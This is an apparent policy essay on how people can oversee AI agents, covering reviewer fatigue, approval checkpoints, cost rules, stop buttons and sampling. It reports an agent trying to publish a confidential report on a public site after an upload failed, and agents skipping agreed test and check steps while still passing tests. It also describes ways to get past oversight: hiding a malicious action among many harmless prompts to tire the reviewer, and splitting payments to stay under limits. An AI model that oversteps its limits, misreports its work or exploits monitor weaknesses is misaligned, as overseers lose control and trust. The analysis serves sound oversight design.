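The median approved affidavit had 979 words. An average adult reading non-fiction would need about four minutes to read it, but the median approval took 2 minutes and 50 seconds, including the time to issue the warrant. Judges read faster than most people and can skip standard wording, but de Figueiredo and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.069) between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it. Length did matter somewhat once they controlled for other factors. Formulaic requests to test a drunk driver's blood don't explain the speed, since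 the median approval took only 21 seconds longer without them.

The Utah courts dispute the findings. The judiciary told KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants*, 2026) that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that its own records show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. This conflicts less than it appears to with the researchers' figure of three minutes, which is a median. A few very long reviews raise an average a lot, including any in which a judge opened the file and left it open while doing something else. De Figueiredo and colleagues calculated an average of about nine minutes from the same data as their median, after removing the 17 most extreme cases.

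They also concede that nobody knows how long a review should take. If officers mostly submit sound applications, a judge should approve most of them, and in some districts a prosecutor commonly checks them first. So the figures can't show how many bad warrants judges approved. But de Figueiredo and colleagues found clear failures of review in a random sample of approved warrants they read.

Workload doesn't explain the short review times, because the judges were handling far fewer than 200 warrants a day. In 2019 officers across Utah submitted about 37 applications a day, and each of the state's eight judicial districts typically had one judge on call. That averages fewer than five per judge, although busy districts had more and the judge on call had other urgent decisions to make. The software doesn't explain them either, since an American study from 1985, long before electronic warrants,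 found a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds across 84 proceedings.

A better explanation is that judges expect to approve. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges finish quickly if everything looks normal and slow down if something doesn't. Denials took a median of 6 minutes and 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals, although in principle a judge can stop reading as soon as one essential element is missing. The form may also contribute, because judges have to give a reason for denying a warrant, but the document for approving one is already mostly filled in. Sterz and colleagues warned about this imbalance.

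These are trained professionals with secure jobs, deciding whether armed officers may enter someone's home. If they spend three minutes on a typical request when they get a handful a day, a company shouldn't assume that its clerk will study each payment just because there are few.

### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

In the June 2026 paper discussed earlier, Turan models what happens when a reviewer has a limited capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes until they have answered a certain number of prompts, C. After that, the chance that they catch a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further prompt, until it reaches 20% and stays there. If ℓ is the number of prompts so far, the reviewer's reliability is:

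r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Suppose C is 25. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th prompt, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A guard is software that scores each action's risk and sends the reviewer only the actions that score above a threshold. If the threshold is high, dangerous actions that the guard underrates go ahead without review. Lowering it catches more of these but also sends the reviewer more harmless actions, which use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. The safest threshold can therefore lie somewhere between sending very few actions and sending nearly all of them.

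Turan ran this model on the paper's 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of which called for a human's approval or an outright block.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

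In each case, asking about everything was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's limits by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and the guard asked about 88% of harmless actions, a malicious action that came after 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time. When the guard asked about only 26% of harmless actions, the attacker's success rate stayed at zero until there were about 100 of them. A fraudster might send the purchasing agent dozens of small, odd-looking invoices before the forged one.

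These results all come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says the result follows from that assumption. Asking reviewers to approve everything is a mistake if they tire as fast as Turan assumed, but it may not be if they tire slowly.

Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that reviewers get worse, but its results don't match the rest of Turan's curve. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, less than the 20% Turan assigns to a completely exhausted reviewer. Turan's model also leaves out recovery, so taking a break has no effect.

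### Two hundred prompts or twenty

The purchasing agent's clerk reviews payments, not shell commands, so Anthropic's figures are only a rough guide. Suppose they apply anyway, and that the clerk catches 17% of serious errors in the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% in the remaining 150. If the errors are spread evenly, the clerk's average over the day is:

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) ÷ 200 = 8%

With 2 serious errors a day, the clerk catches 0.16 of them, or about one every six working days.

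Suppose the agent asks about only 20 actions a day, and these include an average of 1.8 of the day's 2 errors. All 20 prompts fall in the early part of the session, so the clerk catches 17% of the 1.8 errors, or 0.31 a day. With 90% fewer prompts, the clerk catches nearly twice as many errors.

In a year of 250 working days, the agent makes 500 serious errors. The clerk catches about 40 of them when asked about every action and about 77 when asked about only the 20 riskiest each day, so more than 420 go through either way. If a legislature capped approvals at, say, 50 a day per person, it would prevent the worst of the decline, but the first 50 approvals would still be unreliable. These figures don't support 50 or any other number as a safe limit.

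The larger gain would have to come from better reviews. In the 50 minutes that 200 hurried approvals take, the clerk could spend two and a half minutes on each of 20 requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about 76% of unsafe requests when they had the most helpful prompt. A clerk who matched that would catch about 1.4 errors a day instead of 0.31. That estimate is surely optimistic, because only about one in eleven of the clerk's requests would be bad, a far smaller share than in that study. It also assumes that the clerk spends the extra time on the payments. Utah's judges mostly didn't read their warrants slowly, even though they had few enough to do so.

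The calculation also depends on which 20 actions the agent asks about. If it picked them at random, they would contain only 0.2 errors on an average day, and the clerk would catch 0.03, far fewer than when asked about all 200. For the clerk to catch as many as when asked about all 200, the 20 actions must include about 0.94 of the day's 2 errors. Asking less often therefore helps only if the company can pick out nearly half of the serious errors in advance.

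## Which actions should wait for approval?

If an agent takes 200 actions a day and its company can't have someone carefully review them all, the company has to choose where the agent stops for approval. There are four main places for a checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | What the human can still change | What slips past |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the work starts, on the plan | The goal, the method and the limits | Wrong assumptions the plan doesn't mention, events after approval, and departures from the plan |
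| Before every action | The next action | Errors a tired reviewer misses, and harm that only shows across several actions |
| Before irreversible or outward-facing actions | The risky action, and most of the work leading up to it | Risky actions that look routine, and small harms that add up |
| Before anyone uses the finished result | Whether to use it, correct it or start again | Anything that has already affected the outside world |

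### Why users reject so many plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. But plans may also need changing more often. A typical prompt asks whether the agent may run a harmless command, while a plan contains dozens of choices, and a user may reject it because of any one of them.

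Some evidence supports each reading. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers plan a software feature with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Reviewing and revising the plan took 8.2 minutes on average, including the agent's rewriting time, whereas people usually answer a permission prompt in seconds. But 23 of the developers' 54 separate requests only asked for an explanation or a change in presentation, and asking for a better layout doesn't mean the developer has caught an error.

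People also review plans less carefully in their own work. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result.

To separate the two readings, researchers would have to test whether people reject bad plans more often than good ones. The closest test is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks. The assistant's plans for the three riskiest tasks were all flawed, and many participants trusted them anyway. Participants who could edit plans sometimes made good ones worse. In one task, the assistant succeeded 95% of the time with its original plan, but only 75% when participants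 could edit it first.

So the 39% figure is weak evidence that users catch dangerous plans. It probably shows mainly that users know what they want and will say so when asked. That is still a good reason to ask them early, when changing course takes a few minutes.

### A good plan can still go wrong

Approving a plan doesn't show that the agent followed it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent. In most of them, the agent had instructions to follow steps such as finding a bug, reproducing it, fixing it and testing the fix. Nothing in the software enforced the steps. Some models usually skipped a step, and compliance fell by 13% on average on a harder set of problems. The models were fairly old, and the steps came from the agent's software, not from a plan a user had approved.

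Felder and colleagues tested newer models on plans that people had approved, checking whether the agents carried out the changes that developers had asked for. With the ordinary plan modes, the agents carried out 11 of the 18 changes. Six of the seven failures involved tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages, steps that would have helped a human find other mistakes. One agent built only the server side of a feature and left out the planned web and mobile changes, yet its work passed every test that the researchers had written for the feature.

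Better records seem to help. Felder and colleagues also built a planning tool that attaches a check to each stage of the plan and has the agent record evidence that the check passed. With this tool, the agents followed 31 of 33 requests. The two sets of requests differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. The tool also made developers more willing to let the agent work alone, though they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the software.

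Developers who trust the agent to follow its plan may not notice such gaps. Several developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) checked the plan instead of the code.

An agent can follow a good plan and still make a bad choice that a reviewer couldn't have caught by reading the plan. In an experiment by He and colleagues, one plan correctly told the assistant to select a travel itinerary, but the assistant usually picked one that didn't match the request. It got the right result 6% of the time when it worked alone from its original plan, compared with 23% when users could correct individual steps.

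The purchasing agent has the same problem. At nine o'clock the clerk approves a plan to pay the paper supplier's genuine invoice. At noon a fraudster emails new bank details, and the agent sends the payment to that account, which the clerk never approved.

### Stopping before the point of no return

If every action needed approval, the clerk could stop that payment but would probably miss it among the day's 200 prompts. The company can instead let the agent read invoices, compare prices and fill in forms freely, and require approval before it sends money or messages. Until the agent sends something, the company can usually discard the work with little loss. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention before changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects anyone other than the person who delegated the task.

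The same action can be routine or harmful depending on its consequences. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the upload. Saving a file in a different location is usually harmless, but nobody can reliably recall a confidential report from a public website.

Several agent platforms already work this way. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to ask the user before taking actions with real-world consequences. It also requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the user to confirm an action or hand it back to the user to change its details, and LangChain's software lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. Editing lets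 a clerk who spots an order for ten times too much toner correct the quantity instead of cancelling the order.

Some developers propose relaxing these requirements as an agent proves reliable. That makes sense for frequent, low-value orders, but it is riskier when an invoice might be forged, because an agent that has never received a forged invoice can have a perfect record without being able to recognise one.

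Payment systems can also separate approval of a task from approval of a purchase. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which keeps signed records of both. An "Intent Mandate" records the user's instructions, such as a price limit, and a "Cart Mandate" confirms the specific purchase. If the user approved only the instructions, these records would make it harder for a company to claim that the user had approved the purchase.

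A checkpoint just before an irreversible action can come too late when the decision depends on evidence the agent selected, as with the photographer's supposed double billing. The clerk can still refuse, but only by reopening the invoices and redoing part of the work.

### Checking the finished result

Reviewing only the finished result works well when the agent's work has not yet had any effect. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent that drafts memos on the source of private banking customers' wealth. The agent can't make decisions about customers, so a reviewer who finds a mistake in the draft can correct it before anyone relies on it. The same check wouldn't prevent a mistaken payment by the purchasing agent, because the money would already have been sent.

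*When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that a concise final report can hide the step at which the decisive action occurred. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often only glanced over the agent's output, though one insisted on reading and approving every line. When a developer asks the agent to fix a mistake, it may change other parts of the program, so the developer has to review everything again.

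### Singapore's four triggers

Singapore's government launched the framework on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It is guidance for organisations, not a statute. The current version, from May and June, recommends human approval in four kinds of case:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
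- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- Cases the user has chosen, such as purchases above a certain amount

IMDA also advises on the form of approval. A yes or no may be enough for database access, but a reviewer may need to edit a complex plan, and a company can require a written justification for approving or rejecting a high-risk action. If the reviewer is unreachable, or the agent attempts something new that no policy covers, the system should refuse by default.

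The list of irreversible actions is too broad to use as it stands. The purchasing agent makes payments and sends messages for much of the day, so the clerk would face well over a hundred prompts and soon stop reading them properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a similar list but adds a limit on how much each reviewer handles. Above that limit, the company must slow the agents down, pause some of them or add reviewers.

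Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, is more selective. It sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. For 60% of requests, such as password resets, its agent acts without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and waits for an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A company that doubts its reviewers would catch a serious error can also keep the task away from the agent. For example, the purchasing agent's standing instructions put the list of approved bank accounts off limits.

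### When is an approval worth its cost?

A company needs some way to decide which payments are worth interrupting the clerk for. Approval is worth its cost when:

chance of error × loss from the error × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of review

Suppose 1% of orders are wrong and a wrong order loses its full value. The clerk catches 17% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session. A review takes three minutes, which costs £1.50 at £30 an hour.

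| Order | Expected saving from review | Cost of review | Worth reviewing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £5,000 | 1% × £5,000 × 17% = £8.50 | £1.50 | Yes |
| £50 | 1% × £50 × 17% = 8.5 pence | £1.50 | No |

Asking for approval breaks even on an order of about £880. If the clerk is tired and catches only 5% of errors, the break-even point rises to £3,000. Asking about too many small orders can therefore make asking about medium-sized ones cost more than it saves.

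The loss should include only what the company can't recover, and the chance of error should match the kind of action. If the company can return £5,000 of unwanted toner for a £40 fee, reviewing the order saves an expected 7 pence. If 10% of payments to newly changed bank accounts are fraudulent, reviewing a £1,000 payment to one saves an expected £17. The payment should therefore wait for approval and the toner order should go through, whereas a simple spending limit would do the opposite.

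*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule. The agent checks with a human when its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. This rule is easier to program, but it doesn't account for whether the human is likely to catch a mistake.

The cost rule leaves out the cost of wrongly blocking good orders. If the clerk blocks 3% of them and each delay costs £20, every review costs another 59 pence on average. The rule also treats a tiny chance of ruin like any other loss. For a one-in-a-million chance of a £5 million loss, review saves an expected 85 pence, which is too little to justify it under the rule, even if the loss would bankrupt the company.

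The most serious omission is harm to other people. If the agent wrongly withholds £300 from the photographer, the company loses nothing and may even gain, so a rule based on the company's losses would never require approval. Counting her £300 as a loss doesn't fix this, because review would then save only 51 pence. The £300 could still be her rent money, and data protection law may entitle her to human involvement whatever it costs. The company should honour legal rights first and use the cost rule only for the remaining actions.

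Passing the cost test also doesn't make an order safe. The clerk's review of the £5,000 order reduces the expected loss from £50 to £41.50, a net gain of £1.50, but most of the risk remains. If a legislature used the rule to define supervision, a company could justify seeking fewer approvals by employing a careless reviewer, because the rule requires approval for fewer actions when the reviewer catches fewer errors. A company can reasonably use the rule to allocate the clerk's time, but an action that skips approval because review is too expensive is still unsupervised.

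### One large payment split into many

If the company requires approval for any payment above £1,000, a fraudster who wants £5,400 can send six invoices for £900 each, and the agent will pay them all without asking. The agent might also split a large order itself, without intending to deceive, because only smaller orders go through.

People were splitting purchases to stay under approval limits long before AI agents existed. Under American government guidance on purchase cards, an employee has split a purchase if they buy similar items in several transactions, knew the total need at the first one, and that total exceeds the limit. The guidance also covers several employees under one supervisor who divide a purchase between them. The accounting firm KPMG lists "micro-structuring", many small transfers just under a threshold, among the warning signs in payments by AI agents, and advises companies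 to watch sequences of events rather than isolated ones.

A test based on what the buyer knew is hard to apply to an agent, which may discover what it needs one item at a time. A cumulative limit doesn't depend on what the agent knew. Suppose the agent can pay each supplier a total of £1,000 a week before it must ask. The first £900 invoice goes through, but a second would bring the total to £1,800, so it needs approval. The company can lose at most £1,000 a week to that supplier before someone has a chance to stop it.

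The fraudster can respond in several ways:

- **Using six supplier names.** Each stays under the limit, so the company also needs a limit on total payments to new suppliers.
- **Sending one invoice a week.** At £900 a week, the fraudster collects £46,800 in a year. A quarterly or annual limit would catch this sooner.
- **Targeting several agents.** If each agent has its own allowance, the fraudster can use them all. The limit must apply to the company's account, not to each agent separately.

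Cumulative limits also hold up many legitimate purchases. A supplier that delivers £900 of paper every Monday will exceed a quarterly limit of £5,000 in the sixth week, and after that every delivery needs approval unless the clerk raises the limit. Cumulative limits work best when the company knows the correct total in advance. Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, based on salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any transfer above it. Purchasing is less predictable, so a ceiling high enough for a busy month leaves room for fraud in a quiet month.

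When a payment triggers the cumulative limit, the prompt must also show the earlier payments, because a request to pay £900 to a familiar name looks routine on its own. Seeing six similar invoices in a fortnight from a supplier that normally bills once a month gives the clerk a reason to investigate. Reviewing a single £500 order saves an expected 85 pence, less than the £1.50 the review costs. Reviewing ten related orders together saves an expected £8.50, which justifies the review if the clerk can judge them as a group in three minutes.

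Software can't easily track some harms by adding up a total. The research-group head's agent leaked her manuscript through a series of individually reasonable emails, and no spending limit would have stopped it. A limit on how many people receive the same unpublished file might have, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that the software coordinating a group of agents should request human review when costs accumulate or when it detects unusual behaviour across their work. The second trigger could catch patterns nobody wrote a limit for, if the software can recognise them.

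A cumulative limit doesn't make the earlier actions supervised. By the time the second £900 invoice triggers an approval request, the first payment has already gone out, and rejecting the second won't reverse it.

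## Is the power to watch and stop a system enough?

Instead of asking for approval, the purchasing agent could act freely while the clerk watches and stops anything that looks wrong. The clerk can prevent a particular harm this way only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm can't be undone

The time to notice includes any time the clerk spends at lunch. The time to decide includes looking up whatever the clerk needs to know, and the time to stop lasts until the system halts.

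### Ten seconds or a day

Suppose the agent's payments settle in ten seconds, and after that only the recipient can send the money back. The clerk watches a live list and can cancel any payment that hasn't settled. Even if the clerk notices a payment to a fraudster within a second, checking the contract and bank details takes three minutes, and just looking at the name and amount takes fifteen seconds. Either way, the payment settles before the clerk finishes. The EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system, but that ability achieves little if the stop comes this late.

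The button can still limit a run of errors. With 200 actions in an eight-hour day, the agent acts about every 144 seconds. If it starts paying six forged invoices in a row and the clerk recognises the fraud after five minutes, three payments will have gone through, but the clerk can stop the other three. If the first payment empties the account, however, stopping the agent afterwards does not reduce the loss.

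Now suppose the company holds every payment until five o'clock and lets the clerk cancel any of them before then. The clerk has eight hours to do a three-minute check on a payment submitted at nine in the morning. The screen and the button are the same as before, but the delay has turned a nominal power into a real one. The clerk can also compare the day's invoices side by side, and a supplier who receives an automatic notice about a change to its bank account has time to phone if it didn't request the change.

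A payment the agent makes at 4:58 leaves only two minutes, so the company also needs a cut-off, perhaps four o'clock, after which payments wait until the next day. Otherwise a fraudster who knows the schedule will send invoices late in the afternoon.

The delay doesn't give the clerk more working hours, so the clerk still can't check all 200 actions carefully in a day. If the clerk does nothing, the money goes out at five, whereas under an approval rule it would stay in the account. A hold therefore suits payments that are probably fine and can wait a day. A payment to a new bank account should still need approval.

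### Why experienced users interrupt more

Programmers seem to move from approving an agent's actions towards watching it work as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when users still approved each action by hand by default. It measured interruptions per turn. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

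| | Newer users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the study reports the two trends separately, so it doesn't show that the people who approve automatically are the same ones who interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions are also not representative of everyone who tried the agent, since those who disliked it probably stopped using it long before.

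Users' reasons for interrupting don't tell us much about safety either. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Most of these interruptions look like ordinary steering towards the result the user wanted, though some of the corrections may have prevented serious damage.

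Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. It stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches.

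For programming, watching may well be better than approving, mainly because approving works so badly. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, so a person watching the work wouldn't need to be very vigilant to improve on that. Programmers can also test code before releasing it and undo most mistakes, which gives them plenty of time to intervene. In the customers' data, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But the purchasing agent sends emails and money all day, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. The study also didn't measure how many harmful actions users missed while watching.

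Anthropic advises policymakers to focus on "whether humans are in a position to effectively monitor and intervene" rather than require approval of every action. The test's weakness is that a person can be well placed to intervene but not be watching.

### The driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat and could take control at any moment by braking or steering. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the federal safety board (NTSB), reconstructs the six seconds before the crash.

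| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
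| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up too late.

The operator on the Tempe trip was able to intervene. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents, and that in one of them a safety driver took control to avoid a head-on collision. But the Tempe operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

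The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, so the company should have expected complacency and wandering attention. An in-car camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its cars. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests.

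Unlike the end-of-day hold on payments, Uber's one-second pause in braking delayed the response to a danger without delaying the harm itself. Uber added the pause because it feared false alarms, and the pause also gave the operator a chance to take over. But the car kept moving at over 40 miles an hour, and nothing told her that the pause had begun.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. A law that counts watching as supervision should require something similar, because a company can't show that someone was watching just by employing them to do it.

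### Medicare's three grades

American hospitals and clinics have long had to decide how close a doctor must be while someone else does the work. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays for most diagnostic tests only if a doctor or another qualified practitioner supervises them at the required grade. eCFR's *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests* defines the grades as they stood in July 2026. The last column applies them to the purchasing agent.

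| Grade | What the doctor must do | A rough equivalent for the purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | Keep overall direction and control, and take responsibility for staff training and equipment, without having to be present | The head of purchasing writes standing instructions and inspects the results on Fridays |
| Direct | Be in the office suite and immediately available to help and direct throughout | The clerk is on duty, can see payments as the agent makes them, and can cancel them in time |
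| Personal | Be in the room during the procedure | The clerk watches every step of one task |

Doctors can now provide direct supervision remotely. The *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says that supervision by live audio and video counts permanently from 1 January 2026, except for some surgical services. Audio alone doesn't count. The law firm Venable (2026) says the remote supervisor must be able to see and hear the service in real time and intervene immediately. By the same reasoning, a clerk working from home could supervise the agent through a live view with a working stop button, but an hourly email summary wouldn't be enough.

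Medicare sets the grade of supervision for each kind of procedure, so a clinic can need different grades for two tests on the same patient. A legislature could do the same for each kind of action an agent takes. General supervision seems right for ordering toner that the company can return, and direct supervision for ordinary payments held until five o'clock. Personal supervision might suit the agent's first attempt at an unfamiliar job, such as moving supplier records to a new system.

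No grade of supervision amounts to approval, since even a doctor in the room doesn't authorise each movement of a technician's hands. If a payment to a new bank account settles in ten seconds, it needs approval under any grade of supervision.

The level of supervision can also change during a job. For some long, low-risk treatments, a 2020 edition of the Medicare manual from HHS, the federal health department, required direct supervision at the start and allowed general supervision once the practitioner judged the patient stable. The practitioner had to record when the change happened. A company could similarly watch a new agent closely at first and less closely later, as long as the agent's early work included hard cases such as forged invoices.

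Medicare's grades of supervision also depend on a trained person doing the work. A technician who sees a patient struggling to breathe stops and calls the doctor, but an agent fooled by a forged invoice doesn't call anyone. The same grade therefore gives less protection when an agent does the work.

### One clerk watching twenty agents

Requiring a supervisor to be "immediately available" limits how many things one person can supervise. The HHS manual says that a doctor isn't immediately available while performing another procedure they can't interrupt. It also says that supervising includes being able to take over, not just to respond to an emergency. Noridian's *Incident To*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, reminds doctors to comply with state limits on how many employees one person can adequately supervise.

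Suppose the company runs several purchasing agents, and each sends the clerk 12 alerts a day that take three minutes each to handle, or 36 minutes in total. Five agents would take up three hours of the clerk's eight-hour day, so if the alerts arrive at random, about three in eight would come while the clerk is dealing with another. Twenty agents would need 12 hours a day.

If the other 19 agents wait while the clerk spends three minutes on one alert, the company loses time. If they carry on, they take about 24 actions with nobody watching. Alerts may also come in bunches, since a fraudster can send the same forged invoice to every agent at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists this kind of overload as a concern, describing oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

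Errors that trigger no alert are even harder to catch. If the clerk looks at each of the 20 agents for 30 seconds, a full round takes ten minutes. An agent that goes wrong just after the clerk moves on can take about four more actions before the clerk looks again. Holding payments until the end of the day solves the timing problem, but the clerk would then have 4,000 actions to check, with about seven seconds for each.

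I can't derive a safe number of agents per person from this, because it depends on how often the agents raise alerts and how long each alert takes to handle. But a company shouldn't count an agent as under direct supervision while its only supervisor is busy with something that can't wait. The company could have the software pause the supervisor's other agents until the supervisor is free, which would also mean that understaffing delays the company's own work.

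### A stop button nobody has pressed

An unused stop button may mean that nothing has gone wrong. If a system makes one serious error in five years, we learn almost nothing about its supervisor from a year without a stop. The purchasing agent makes about 500 serious errors a year. If the clerk had even a 1% chance of stopping each one, the probability of a year without a stop would be about 0.7%. For this agent, an unused button is strong evidence that the clerk isn't catching errors.

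Frequent interruptions don't prove good supervision either, since people also interrupt an agent because it is slow. Interventions can also fall while results improve. On Anthropic employees' hardest tasks, Claude Code's success rate doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

A company can learn more from a drill. It could add a harmless test payment to the list without warning and time how long the clerk takes to cancel it. If that takes 20 minutes, a ten-minute hold is too short, however reliable the button is. The company should repeat the drill on a busy afternoon with the clerk's usual twenty agents running, because a result from a quiet morning with one agent is weak evidence of how quickly the clerk would cancel a payment while watching all of them.

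## Can sampling or an AI reviewer replace human approval?

If a company's purchasing agent takes 200 actions a day and a person can't check them all, the clerk could check a random few, or another AI model could check them all. Whether either is good enough depends on what the approval was for.

Approval can catch errors, as when the clerk stops a payment to a fraudster. It can also give consent, so that the action goes ahead on the authority of someone entitled to decide. Suppose the agent finds decent desks at a fair price and orders forty. A reviewer looking for mistakes would find none, but nobody at the company decided to buy desks. Finally, approval can make a person answerable for the decision. When the photographer asks why her money hasn't arrived, someone should have to explain the decision and take responsibility.

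Careful approval by the right person serves all of these purposes at once, so legislators have had little reason to specify which purpose they care about. They have to specify it if they allow a substitute, because the substitute may serve one purpose well and another not at all.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. Human review becomes less strict in stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

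| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, by two physicians independently | Before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every case | Afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of at least 10%, plus every reported side effect | The sample monthly |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. The AI must also have caught every "hard stop", a case it has to block or pass to a human, such as a pregnant patient or severe acne. If a severe adverse event occurs later, the company must report it within 24 hours and have humans review every prescription again.

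This is a sensible way to introduce sampling, because the company must earn the right to use it and can lose that right. But the early stages provide less evidence of safety than they might seem to. Even if 3% of prescriptions caused serious harm, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the first 100 patients were seriously harmed. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which adds evidence if those cases resembled those of real patients.

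Agreement is also a lenient test when serious errors are rare. The purchasing agent is right 99% of the time, so it would easily reach 95% agreement with a perfect reviewer. Utah set stricter targets for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs over 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000. The purchasing agent would probably pass the 98% test and have a slightly less than even chance of passing the 99% test, while making two serious errors a day.

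Careless reviewers inflate the measure further, since a physician who approves everything unread agrees with the AI every time. Utah's use of two physicians for Nolla's first patients reduces that risk. The risk would fall further if the physicians wrote down the treatment they would choose before seeing the AI's choice.

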